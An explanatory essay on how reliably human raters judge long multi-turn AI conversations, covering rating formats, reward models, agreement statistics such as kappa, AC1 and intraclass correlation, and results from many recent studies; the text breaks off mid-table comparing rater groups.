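# How reliably people judge long, multi-turn conversations

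## What do raters do with a transcript, and how is their reliability measured?

Developers of AI chat systems ask people, called raters, to read transcripts of whole conversations between a user and an assistant and answer a question about how good each one is. They use the answers to train new models, rank existing ones, and check whether an automatic judge, a language model that grades conversations, can replace a human rater. These uses all assume that a second rater would give much the same answer and that the answer is right.

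An invented conversation shows why neither question has an obvious answer. A user is planning three days in a hilly city with an elderly father. In turn 1 (a turn is one message by one participant), the user says that the father cannot climb stairs and asks the assistant to leave out anything that requires it. The plans for the first two days, in turns 2 and 4, respect this. In turn 5 the user asks for somewhere to watch the sunset, and in turn 6 the assistant recommends a church tower with a spiral staircase. The user, who may not have noticed the problem, doesn't object and in turn 7 asks about the last day, when it may rain. The reply in turn 8 is excellent. It suggests an aquarium with lifts, the right tram to get there, and a café next door. In turn 9 the user says thank you.

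### Score it, compare it, or find the fault

The simplest task is a holistic rating, a single score for the whole conversation, such as 1 to 5 or pass/fail. One rater may give the trip-planning transcript a 4 because the user left satisfied and most of the plan works. Another may give it a 2 because the stairs were the one thing the user asked the assistant to remember. Both have read carefully, but their scores don't show their reasons. Some projects therefore collect more specific scores before asking for an overall judgment. In *InterMT* (2025), which covers conversations that mix text and images, crowdworkers rated single turns on four qualities and the full conversation on five before giving a preference.

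In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two conversations and picks the better one. If a second version of the trip had the assistant find a viewpoint with a lift but handle the rainy day badly, the rater would have to weigh a forgotten instruction against a weak ending, and people would do that differently. One remedy is to narrow the question. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters compared conversations with AI agents on a single named criterion and were told to ignore everything else, even if the better conversation on that criterion had failed its task. They had to choose one even when they could hardly tell the two apart, in which case they marked their confidence as 0 (a guess) rather than 50 or 100. Forced choice gives every pair a label, but some of those labels are guesses that can be identified only by their confidence marks.

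The rater can also mark the turn where the conversation went wrong. Here that is turn 6, and a rater who marks it has shown that they saw the slip, which a score or a preference cannot show. Researchers also ask raters to do this for runs by AI agents, where the record (a trajectory) includes tool calls and their results as well as messages. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators with at least a year's experience building and debugging multi-agent systems read failed runs and named the agent at fault and the step where the failure began. One annotator labeled each run first, and a label became final only when all three agreed. This is a sensible way to get good labels, but because the procedure required unanimity, the final agreement doesn't show how often three people working alone would have picked the same step.

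A rater can also prefer the right conversation for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (2026) tests automatic judges, but its scoring rule would also suit people. The judge has to name the better of two conversations, the turn (in this test, a user message and its reply) that contains the flaw, and the type of flaw. It gets no credit for picking the right conversation if the rest is wrong. One type of flaw is a plausible-sounding reply that violates an instruction given early in the conversation, as in the church tower example.

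### From judgments to a reward model

Much of the demand for these judgments comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People cannot grade every output of a model in training, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and use this reward model to grade the outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got this to work on Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what the agent did. The raters' job was easy by today's standards, because they compared two video clips of one or two seconds each and answered in three to five seconds on average. They could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them.

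The reward model gives each item a number R, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices, so mistaken choices distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference. Under that assumption, a rater gets even the clearest comparison wrong 5% of the time.

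*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to a whole conversation, which gets a single score. It also points out that the usual preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. Such pairs give a reward model little chance to learn to recognize when a later turn conflicts with an earlier one.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, want raters to compare complete conversations for a different reason: the value of a turn often depends on what comes after it. Their example is a chatbot that answers a question with another question. This can look less helpful than a direct answer, and a rater who sees only that turn can't know whether the extra question led to a better answer later.

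Training still does not always follow this advice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which human ratings and pairwise preferences calibrate the reward model, but the developers cut each conversation down to its first user turn. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) includes training on longer exchanges. The reward for a whole run is the mean of the scores for its replies, so one bad reply among twenty has little effect on the reward.

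A rater who does read the whole transcript has more to remember than one who reads a single request and reply, which often fit on one screen. In the trip-planning transcript, the rater has to remember the stairs through four more messages before they matter, and nothing in turn 6 looks wrong by itself. Contradictions are harder still to catch because any reply can conflict with any earlier one, so four replies make six pairs to check and twenty make 190. In a pairwise comparison, the rater does all this for two conversations and has to avoid confusing them. Li and colleagues describe comparing long conversations as much slower and more demanding than judging single replies, but they offer this as a reason to generate training pairs by machine and did not measure it.

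### Putting a number on agreement

Conversations rarely have an answer key, so researchers usually give the same transcripts to several raters and compare how well their ratings match. This tests reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree.

The plainest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, warns that it can overestimate reliability, because two people will sometimes match by luck, and more often when one answer is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

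κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned passes and fails at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, missing answers and ordered scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

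Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of luck. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, reasoned that chance agreement happens only when at least one rater guesses, and that raters guess on some items only. For pass-or-fail answers this leads to

AC1 = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of passes across the two raters. With K categories, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Pₑ is the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) over the categories, divided by K − 1, and it can never exceed 0.5.

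Suppose two raters each judge 100 conversations. Both pass 85, both fail 3, and they disagree on 12, with each rater passing six that the other fails. Raw agreement is 0.88. Each rater has passed 91 and failed 9, so for kappa the chance agreement is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.836, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. For AC1 the chance agreement is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164, and AC1 is (0.88 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or about 0.86. The table compares this case with a balanced one that has the same number of disagreements, and with an example of Gwet's.

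| Two raters, two possible answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 both pass, 3 both fail, 12 split | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 44 both pass, 44 both fail, 12 split | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gwet's 125 cases: 118 both positive, 0 both negative, 7 split | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.94 |

(James writes that alpha and Cohen's kappa are mathematically equivalent for two raters with no missing answers. They are close, 0.271 and 0.267 in the first row, but alpha pools the two raters' answers and corrects for small samples, so they differ slightly.)

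The raters in the first two rows disagree equally often, but the share of passes differs. Two people who each passed 91% of items at random would agree 84% of the time, so by Cohen's method the raters agreed only 4.4 percentage points more than chance, out of a possible 16.4. Gwet reasons that guessing would push the answers towards an even split, so when nearly all the answers are the same, the raters were probably not guessing much and little of their agreement was luck. When both raters pass the same share, the two estimates of chance agreement add up to exactly 1. Both are 0.5 when passes and fails are equally common, and they move further apart as the split becomes more uneven.

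Gwet also derived how kappa varies with the share of bad transcripts when the raters' skill stays fixed. Two raters who each judge 95% of good transcripts and 95% of bad ones correctly, and who err independently, will agree 90.5% of the time whatever that share is. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half the transcripts are bad, 0.45 if 5% are bad, and 0.14 if 1% are. A low kappa on a set of mostly good conversations is therefore weak evidence that the raters were careless.

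However, AC1 can be high even when raters rarely agree on which conversations are bad. In the worked example it is 0.86, but when one rater failed a conversation, the other also failed it in only three of nine cases. That is poor agreement if the purpose is to find bad conversations. In Gwet's own example, AC1 is 0.94 even though the two raters never agreed on a negative. Gwet thinks a high figure is intuitive there, which may be right if the rare cases are noise. But someone looking for a rare fault in transcripts needs to know how well raters agree on those cases, so it makes sense to report kappa, AC1 and the raw counts together.

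Kappa and AC1 values also need to be interpreted on separate scales. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", though James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review written for radiologists, warns against applying the kappa ranges to AC1. The kappa of 0.27 is also imprecise because the sample had only 100 conversations and few fails, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.57.

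Published figures show the same gap. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports agreement on labels that sort conversations by type of failure. In one comparison, two of the labels, "the drift" and "the mystery failure", have nearly the same raw agreement, 0.94 and 0.93, but kappas of 0.32 and 0.84. The kappa formula implies that the drift label must have gone to roughly one conversation in twenty and the mystery label to about a third. This effect is arithmetic, so it would hold for both human and automatic labellers.

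But sometimes a low kappa does reflect real disagreement. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether 421 user turns from multi-turn conversations sounded natural. The majority vote was "natural" for 82.1% of the turns, yet kappa was 0.057 and alpha 0.069. The paper attributes the disagreement to fine distinctions between neighbouring labels. That explanation seems inadequate, because the coefficients were calculated after the labels were merged into natural and not natural. Individual annotators also called anywhere from 11.9% to 100% of their turns natural, so some of them were drawing the line in very different places.

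For scores on a longer scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error))

The rater term covers how much harsher or milder some raters are overall, and the error term covers the rest. Suppose one rater gives three conversations 3, 5 and 7 out of ten, and another gives them 1, 3 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1. But the variance between conversations is 4 and the variance between raters is 2, so the intraclass correlation is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. James lists six common versions. Some drop the rater term and measure only consistency, which would give 1 here. Others measure the reliability of the average of several raters, which is higher than that of a single rater (0.80 for the average of these two). Consistency is enough to rank systems only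 if the same people rated every conversation. Otherwise, a system can rank lower because it got a harsher rater.

### Agreeing and being right

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If they all skim a transcript, they may all miss the same problem and pass the conversation. Their judgments then have low validity, the degree to which a judgment measures what it should. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They found that teams rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, although annotators can share a misreading or misinterpret an unclear instruction in the same way.

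Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested this worry experimentally in *Common Law Annotations*. They simulated six research groups, each a pair of the paper's co-authors, and gave them all the same kind of material: short prompts with replies from chatbots of the time, such as GPT-3 and BlenderBot 2. Every pair started from the same one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and used a five-point scale. The two members rated 50 replies separately, discussed the hard cases for half an hour on a recorded call, and rated again. Two of the pairs kept rating the same 50 replies until their average kappa reached 0.7, and then moved on. The other four rated new replies each round and never reached 0.7.

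The successful pairs of raters reached agreement by working out small rules case by case, but each pair worked out different rules. For information content, one pair rewarded specific replies, while the other considered the number of sentences and whether the facts were valid. As a result, agreement was higher within pairs than between them.

The same thing happened when the researchers gave each group's guidelines to crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers using Group 4's guidelines agreed with each other on information content at 0.54, but with workers using the guidelines of Groups 3, 5 or 6 at only 0.15 to 0.20. If Group 4 had published alone, its readers would have had no reason to suspect that other groups understood information content differently.

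The pattern isn't uniform. On appropriateness, average agreement was nearly as high between those four groups (0.38) as within them (0.42), presumably because people already share an idea of what it means for a reply to fit. On information content, workers with Group 1's guidelines agreed less with each other (0.09) than with Group 2's workers (0.13). The study also used only single replies from old systems, and the pairs' agreement may have risen partly because they remembered the replies, which they had just discussed. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the chatbot. One team could decide that a forgotten instruction counts only if the user complains, and another that any breach is a fail. Each team could then rate the trip-planning transcript with excellent internal agreement, even if the two teams reached different verdicts.

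Lee and colleagues mention a related case from 2021, the SummEval collection of rated summaries. Crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well with one another, but the two groups' ratings did not correlate.

Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble, and the trip-planning transcript could run into any of them:

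- A rater who skipped turn 1 has made an error.
- If the guidelines leave open whether a slip counts when the user misses it, the problem is ambiguity, and more careful raters won't fix it.
- If the transcript never reveals whether the tower also has a lift, the question may be impossible to answer from the data.
- If one rater values a warm, useful ending and another values obedience to instructions, the difference is subjective.
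- If the project wanted the views of people who travel with disabled relatives and hired students, it has the wrong raters, however well they agree.

A kappa of 0.27 doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement, and they need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated low agreement as error, rejected the work and withheld pay, although that much disagreement more likely came from a fault in the task.

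One useful check is to give the same rater the same transcript again later. A rater who now answers differently was unsure or careless the first time, or has changed their mind about what the question means. If two raters each repeat their first answer but disagree with each other, the cause is more likely a difference in taste or in how each consistently reads the guidelines. Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found 56 papers reporting it among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. One of their interviewees, who had both run annotation projects and labelled data, did not know "that that's ever been done". Researchers also have not agreed on how long to wait between the two readings. If the wait is short and the transcript is memorable, the check may only test whether the rater remembers the first answer.

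## How far do raters agree about a whole conversation?

Researchers have compared different raters far more often than they have retested the same rater. For whole conversations, reported agreement between raters ranges from barely better than chance to perfect. Much of this variation seems to come from what the raters had to decide.

### Eighteen ratings for each of 200 conversations

The most detailed recent study, *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), used 200 conversations from ReDial, a 2018 collection in which one person recommends films to another. The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers online and asked them to read each transcript from the point of view of the person looking for a film. The raters then rated their agreement with 18 statements on a five-point scale. The statements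 came from CRS-Que, a questionnaire about the user's experience of a recommender, and covered qualities such as accuracy, novelty, trust and rapport.

Each rater read nine of these conversations and a tenth that the researchers knew to be bad. Seven people failed the quality checks, which included spotting the bad conversation. The other 117 provided all 1,053 sets of ratings, four to eight per conversation. The median rater spent about 23 minutes on the ten transcripts, or less than eight seconds per answer including the reading, so the conversations must have been short and the raters must have worked quickly.

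Müller and colleagues modelled the rating that rater j gave conversation i as

yᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, uᵢ is how far the conversation sits above or below it, vⱼ is how mild or harsh the rater is, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. The variances of u, v and ε go into the intraclass correlation given earlier, which yields the reliability of one rater's score. For the average of several raters, Müller and colleagues divided the rater and error variances by the number of raters, which was typically 5.14. The table gives half of their results.

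| Quality | One rater | Average of about five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Intention to use | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Even for accuracy, 70% of the variance in individual scores did not come from differences between the conversations. Müller and colleagues call values under 0.50 poor and values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate. By that standard, all the single-rater figures are poor and 15 of the 18 averages are moderate.

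The figure for humanness calls for some caution because reliability is a share of variance, so it depends on how much the conversations differ as well as on how well people judge them. Both speakers in ReDial were human, so the conversations may have varied little in humanness. But people also seem to disagree a lot on this kind of question, as the annotators in *Useless but Safe?* did about which user turns sounded natural.

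*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.44 for raters judging conversations with nine actual recommender systems, against 0.33 for the same questions on an older set based on ReDial. A wider range of quality in the newer set could explain the gap, but the two sets also differ in other ways, and the averages include ratings of single turns.

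### One impression or eighteen?

Raters' answers to the 18 questions reflected far fewer than 18 separate judgments. Müller and colleagues averaged the ratings for each conversation, correlated every quality with every other, and grouped the ones that rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase formed the most closely correlated group. User control, adaptability and attentiveness formed another, and accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency formed a third. Ratings in all three groups largely followed a single impression of the conversation's overall quality, which the researchers call a halo effect.

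A halo effect is plausible, especially at eight seconds per answer. But the correlations don't prove it, because a recommender who understands the request probably does make more accurate and more useful suggestions. To test this, some people could rate only accuracy and others only trust. If the two ratings then correlated much less, a halo effect would be the likelier explanation.

Five qualities did not fit into the groups: humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability. Müller and colleagues treat them as distinct aspects of a conversation. But they also have the five lowest reliabilities (novelty ties with two others), and noisy scores correlate weakly with everything, so some of their apparent distinctness may be noise. For example, the averages for humanness and satisfaction have reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.69. If their errors were independent, we could expect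 a correlation of at most √(0.41 × 0.69), or 0.53, even if both questions measured the same thing.

### The puzzling zeros

Müller and colleagues also calculated a simpler intraclass correlation from a "one-way" model, which has no term for the rater. It was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities and 0.22 for transparency. They think some raters were so much stricter than others that this hid the differences between conversations, which showed up only when the fuller model took strictness into account.

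This explanation doesn't work, because the fuller model's single-rater formula estimates the variances from leniency and random error separately but then adds them in the denominator. The one-way model mixes them from the start, and the statistics tutorial *Interrater Reliability* points out that such a design cannot separate them. Suppose the conversations contribute 0.30 of the variance, leniency 0.30 and everything else 0.40. The fuller model gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40) and the one-way model gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70), which both equal 0.30. Raters got their conversations at random, so strict raters weren't concentrated on particular ones, and the two methods should have nearly matched for every quality.

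Chance is not a credible explanation either. With 200 conversations and about five raters per conversation, if the true reliability were 0.30, the standard error would be about 0.03. In their power analysis, the researchers calculated an 80% chance of detecting a reliability as low as 0.06.

Krippendorff's alpha is further evidence against the leniency account. It was 0.28 for accuracy and close to the fuller model's figure for every other quality. Alpha compares the scores themselves, so a 5 from a lenient rater and a 3 from a strict one count as a disagreement. Differences in leniency therefore lower alpha, contrary to Müller and colleagues, who take it to measure whether raters put the conversations in the same order. If those differences had masked the signal, alpha should have been near zero too.

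The most likely cause is a problem in the estimation, such as a model fit that stopped at its lower limit of zero. The calculation seems to have worked only for transparency, where both methods gave 0.22. The team has released its annotations and code, so someone could settle this by rerunning the one-way model.

The 0.30 counts differences between strict and mild raters as error, so correcting for them might raise it. Müller and colleagues don't report the separate variances, so we can't tell how much it would rise.

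Differences in leniency do seem to matter in some other studies. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), pairs of raters scored consultations about simulated patients, and they agreed more about which consultations were better than about the exact scores. Their scores correlated at between 0.57 and 0.92, but the intraclass correlation for a single rater, which also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than the other, was only 0.53 to 0.57.

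### How many raters are enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as raters are added. Let T be the variance that comes from the conversations and E the variance from everything else, including leniency. One rater's reliability is r = T / (T + E). When k raters score the same conversations and we average their scores, T stays the same. Their errors partly cancel, and if they are independent, the error variance falls to E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

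R = T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E turns T into r and E into 1 − r, which gives

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

We can also solve this for the number of raters:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 4(1 − r)/r raters per conversation, where r is the reliability of one rater. In the film study, r is 0.30 for accuracy, which gives 9.3, so a project needs 10 raters. For humanness, r is 0.12, which gives 29.3, so it needs 30. A target of 0.9 takes 21 raters for accuracy and 66 for humanness. The first few raters help most. For accuracy, going from one rater to five raises reliability from 0.30 to 0.68, and another five add only 0.13.

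Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) found similar numbers in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. Their participants read or listened to replies from language models, with the earlier conversation shown above, and rated them on a slider from 1 to 100. A single rater's reliability was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.74 and 0.81. They call the text figure near good and the audio figure good, but by the formula, text would need 13 raters to reach 0.8. Participants judged single replies, so we can't tell from these results how many raters a whole conversation needs.

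When raters agree better to begin with, far fewer of them are needed for a reliable average. In the audiology study, averaging two raters raised the reliability of the overall score from 0.57 to 0.73, and a third would raise it to about 0.80.

These are all calculations from the estimated variances, and they rest on the untested assumption that raters' errors are independent. When raters all miss the same fault, their errors are not independent, and a larger panel only makes the wrong answer more repeatable. The formula also treats differences in taste as error. Averaging the ratings of 30 people who want different things from an assistant gives a stable estimate of their mean opinion, which may describe few of them well.

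### When the answer is in the text

Raters can agree almost perfectly on narrow factual questions. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients who interrupt to study AI agents that phone patients after cataract surgery. Two annotators read 60 dialogues and judged whether the agent had asked about redness in the eye. They agreed on all 60 (kappa = 1.00).

Under the instructions, annotators counted a paraphrased question as asked, but not one that the patient cut off. The agent also passed if the patient mentioned redness first. Half of the dialogues contained an interruption.

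On another 60 dialogues, the annotators decided whether the agent had given all three parts of the standard advice about light sensitivity. They agreed on 55 (kappa 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.97). The five disagreements were mainly about how strictly to read one part, the warning signs that mean a patient should have the eye checked.

Raters can disagree about whether an assistant completed the user's task, even though this sounds like another factual question. In a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) independently marked conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, as completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on only 62% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.25.

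The two authors disagreed on 97 of the 254 conversations that both labelled, according to their published counts. In 51 of those, one author chose "not completed" and the other chose "completed". Most of these 51 conversations had no concrete task, as when the user types "Hi" and the model asks how it can help. None of the three labels fits a conversation without a task, so each author had to make up a rule for these cases, and the two rules were opposite.

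If a rule had made both authors call all 51 "not completed", agreement would have been 82% and kappa 0.68. If it had made both call them "completed", agreement would still have been 82% but kappa only 0.50, because a larger share of the labels would then be the same. Not all 51 conversations lacked a task, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Even so, one missing sentence in the instructions probably did more damage than any difficulty in reading the conversations. (The sample was also harder than ordinary WildChat, since the authors chose equal numbers of conversations that an automatic classifier had put under each label.)

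Agreement about skill falls in between. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), young adults worked with a group of AI teammates in 30-minute conversations. Two education experts then rated how well the person resolved conflicts and managed the project. They went through the person's turns one at a time before giving an overall score from 1 to 4 or marking that there was too little evidence for a score. Both experts rated roughly 90 of the conversations. Their kappas were between 0.45 and 0.64, even after several rounds of calibration. The kappas for the scores somewhat overstate agreement, because they leave out conversations in which either expert found too little evidence. The experts were judging the human, but rating an assistant's tact or planning would pose similar problems.

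Raters can agree more closely than this on broad qualities. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), three people rated 175 conversations and reached alphas of 0.76 on whether the tone drifted, 0.78 on the direction of the drift, and 0.96 on whether the turns fitted together. However, part of their job was to check the dataset's existing labels, and raters may agree more easily when checking labels than when choosing them from scratch.

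### Preferences agree less

Raters often disagree about which of two whole conversations is better, and no fact can settle the question. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) generated hotel and restaurant booking conversations of up to 70 turns, with language models playing both the assistant and a user with a given personality. Two raters then judged each of 175 pairs of conversations, choosing the one the user would have found more satisfying or calling a tie. They agreed on 47% of pairs when ties counted as an answer, with a kappa of 0.19. Where both picked a winner, they agreed on 65% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and kappa was 0.30.

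Judging was difficult partly because the users were simulated, so nobody knew which booking they would have preferred. The assistants also did fairly well (85% of bookings succeeded), so many pairs of conversations probably differed mostly in manner. Two raters could agree about what happened in both conversations and still disagree about whether a nervous guest wants more reassurance or a faster booking.

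*AttuneBench* (2026), a conversation-based test of emotional intelligence, reports similar figures for pairwise preferences. Its three raters agreed with one another 58% of the time on average. One pair of raters had a kappa of −0.02, and the other two pairs had kappas of 0.21 and 0.23.

Some of this disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between two replies after three days. They picked the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. This is limited evidence about whole conversations, because only ten people took part and they judged single replies. But if people's choices are this unstable, we shouldn't expect two different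 people to agree much more often.

### What separates the high figures from the low ones

The table puts these results beside a set of clinical ratings of chatbot safety, from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026).

| What the raters judged | Source | Rated by at least two people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ask about eye redness? | Ellis and colleagues | 60 dialogues | 100%, kappa 1.00 |
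| Did it give all three pieces of advice? | Ellis and colleagues | 60 dialogues | 92%, kappa 0.83 |
| Did the tone drift? | *ConvoDrift* | 175 conversations | alpha 0.76 |
| Did the chatbot handle suicide risk safely? | *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 90 conversations | chance-corrected 0.77 |
| How well did a person resolve conflict or manage a project? | Globerson and colleagues | about 90 conversations | kappa 0.45 to 0.64 |
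| Was the user's task completed? | Hicke and Tomlinson | 254 conversations | 62%, kappa 0.25 |
| Which conversation would satisfy the user more? | Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | 175 pairs | 47%, kappa 0.19 (without ties 65%, 0.30) |
| Eighteen qualities of a recommender | Müller and colleagues | 200 conversations | alpha 0.14 to 0.28 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the answers were more concentrated on one option in some rows than in others. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), kappa was 0.81 for whether the replies followed medical guidelines, but −0.01 for another score, even though 97% of the answers on that score matched.

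Even with that caveat, the order makes sense. The highest figures come from questions that raters can answer by pointing to a passage, with rules for borderline cases. The lowest come from questions that ask raters to imagine how someone else felt, or to choose between conversations that may be about equally good. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found a reliability of only 0.27 among three experts rating single replies.

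The suicide-risk ratings come closest to a before-and-after test of revising a rubric. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians used the VERA-MH rubric to rate simulated conversations on five dimensions. They agreed 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% on whether it responded appropriately. The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them as a flow. When three clinicians rated 90 conversations with the later rubric, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77.

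The new rubric may not explain all of the improvement, because the later clinicians had been through calibration, the conversations were different, and the early figures are plain match rates with no correction for chance. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits the changes with helping automatic judges agree with clinicians, which is a separate question from whether clinicians agree with each other. I suspect the narrower questions helped the clinicians too, but testing that properly would require similar groups of people to use each version on the same transcripts.

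Two raters will probably agree on a narrow question, such as whether an agent asked about redness, but the answer doesn't show whether the call was any good. A project can raise its kappa by dropping the questions that people find hard to answer, even if those are the ones its users care about.

### Repeatable rankings from noisy ratings

An older study, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), approached the problem by filtering its raters. Crowdworkers chatted with bots and then rated their own conversations, rather than reading transcripts as outside raters. The ten chatbots were five pre-ChatGPT models, each with and without an invented personality. Workers sent at least ten messages per conversation, then rated seven statements from 0 to 100, such as whether the bot was interesting or repetitive.

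Each worker talked to five ordinary bots and, without knowing it, to one that the researchers had sabotaged. The sabotaged bot replied with random lines from other conversations, with some words swapped for unrelated ones. The researchers kept only the workers who scored this bot significantly lower than the ordinary ones. That removed 76 of the 249 workers in the first run and 109 of 248 in the second. To correct for leniency, they then subtracted each worker's average from that worker's scores and divided by the standard deviation.

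The filter removed a lot of noise. Pairs of workers who had failed it agreed at close to random levels, while pairs who had passed most often had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. But the two workers in a pair had talked to the same bots in separate conversations, often about different topics, so the correlation doesn't measure how far two people would agree about one transcript.

When Ji and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, the bots' average overall scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969. Only the scores for how robotic a bot seemed were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.65.

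Averaging accounts for much of the gap between this result and the far weaker ones in the film study. After filtering, each bot had about 108 conversations in the first run and 84 in the second. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over 95 conversations reaches a reliability of 0.97 even if a single conversation's score has a reliability of only 0.25 as a measure of the bot. A ranking of chatbots can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable even when each individual rating has low reliability.

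Better filtering would probably not have made the individual scores in the film study reliable, because only 6% of its raters failed the checks and those who passed still agreed poorly. Both studies also tested attention with nonsense, and a rater who notices a bot talking gibberish may still miss a staircase in a pleasant travel plan. Someone who wants to know whether one conversation went wrong can't average over a hundred others. They need more raters for that conversation, or a question that a few raters can answer the same way.

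## Does it matter who the rater is?

Three people could read the trip-planning conversation carefully and still rate it differently because they know different things. The user knows what they wanted and whether the plan was useful, but this user said thank you without mentioning the tower stairs, so they would probably give a high score. A crowdworker who reads the transcript later has to guess what mattered most to the user, but can calmly check turn 6 against turn 1 because they have no trip to plan. An expert on accessible travel might know that the tram in turn 8 has a high step, which the other two couldn't learn from the text.

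Researchers use "expert" to mean people who know the subject, people who build chatbots, or people with a lot of practice at rating. Results for one group may not apply to another.

### Four groups rate the same conversations

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. It used 400 30-turn conversations between 46 students and four chatbots from 2020 and 2021. The students rated their own conversations straight afterwards. Three groups of outside raters then read the transcripts: 32 crowdworkers with good track records, eight other students from the same university, and three developers of a different chatbot. All four groups had the same instructions and scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. The crowdworkers covered all 400 conversations, the outside students 228 and the developers 177.

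The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of raters. The right-hand column averages the published figures for the eight qualities.

| Who is compared | Overall quality | Average of eight qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Two outside students | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Two crowdworkers | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Developer and user | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Outside student and user | 0.28 | 0.18 |
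| Crowdworker and user | 0.23 | 0.20 |

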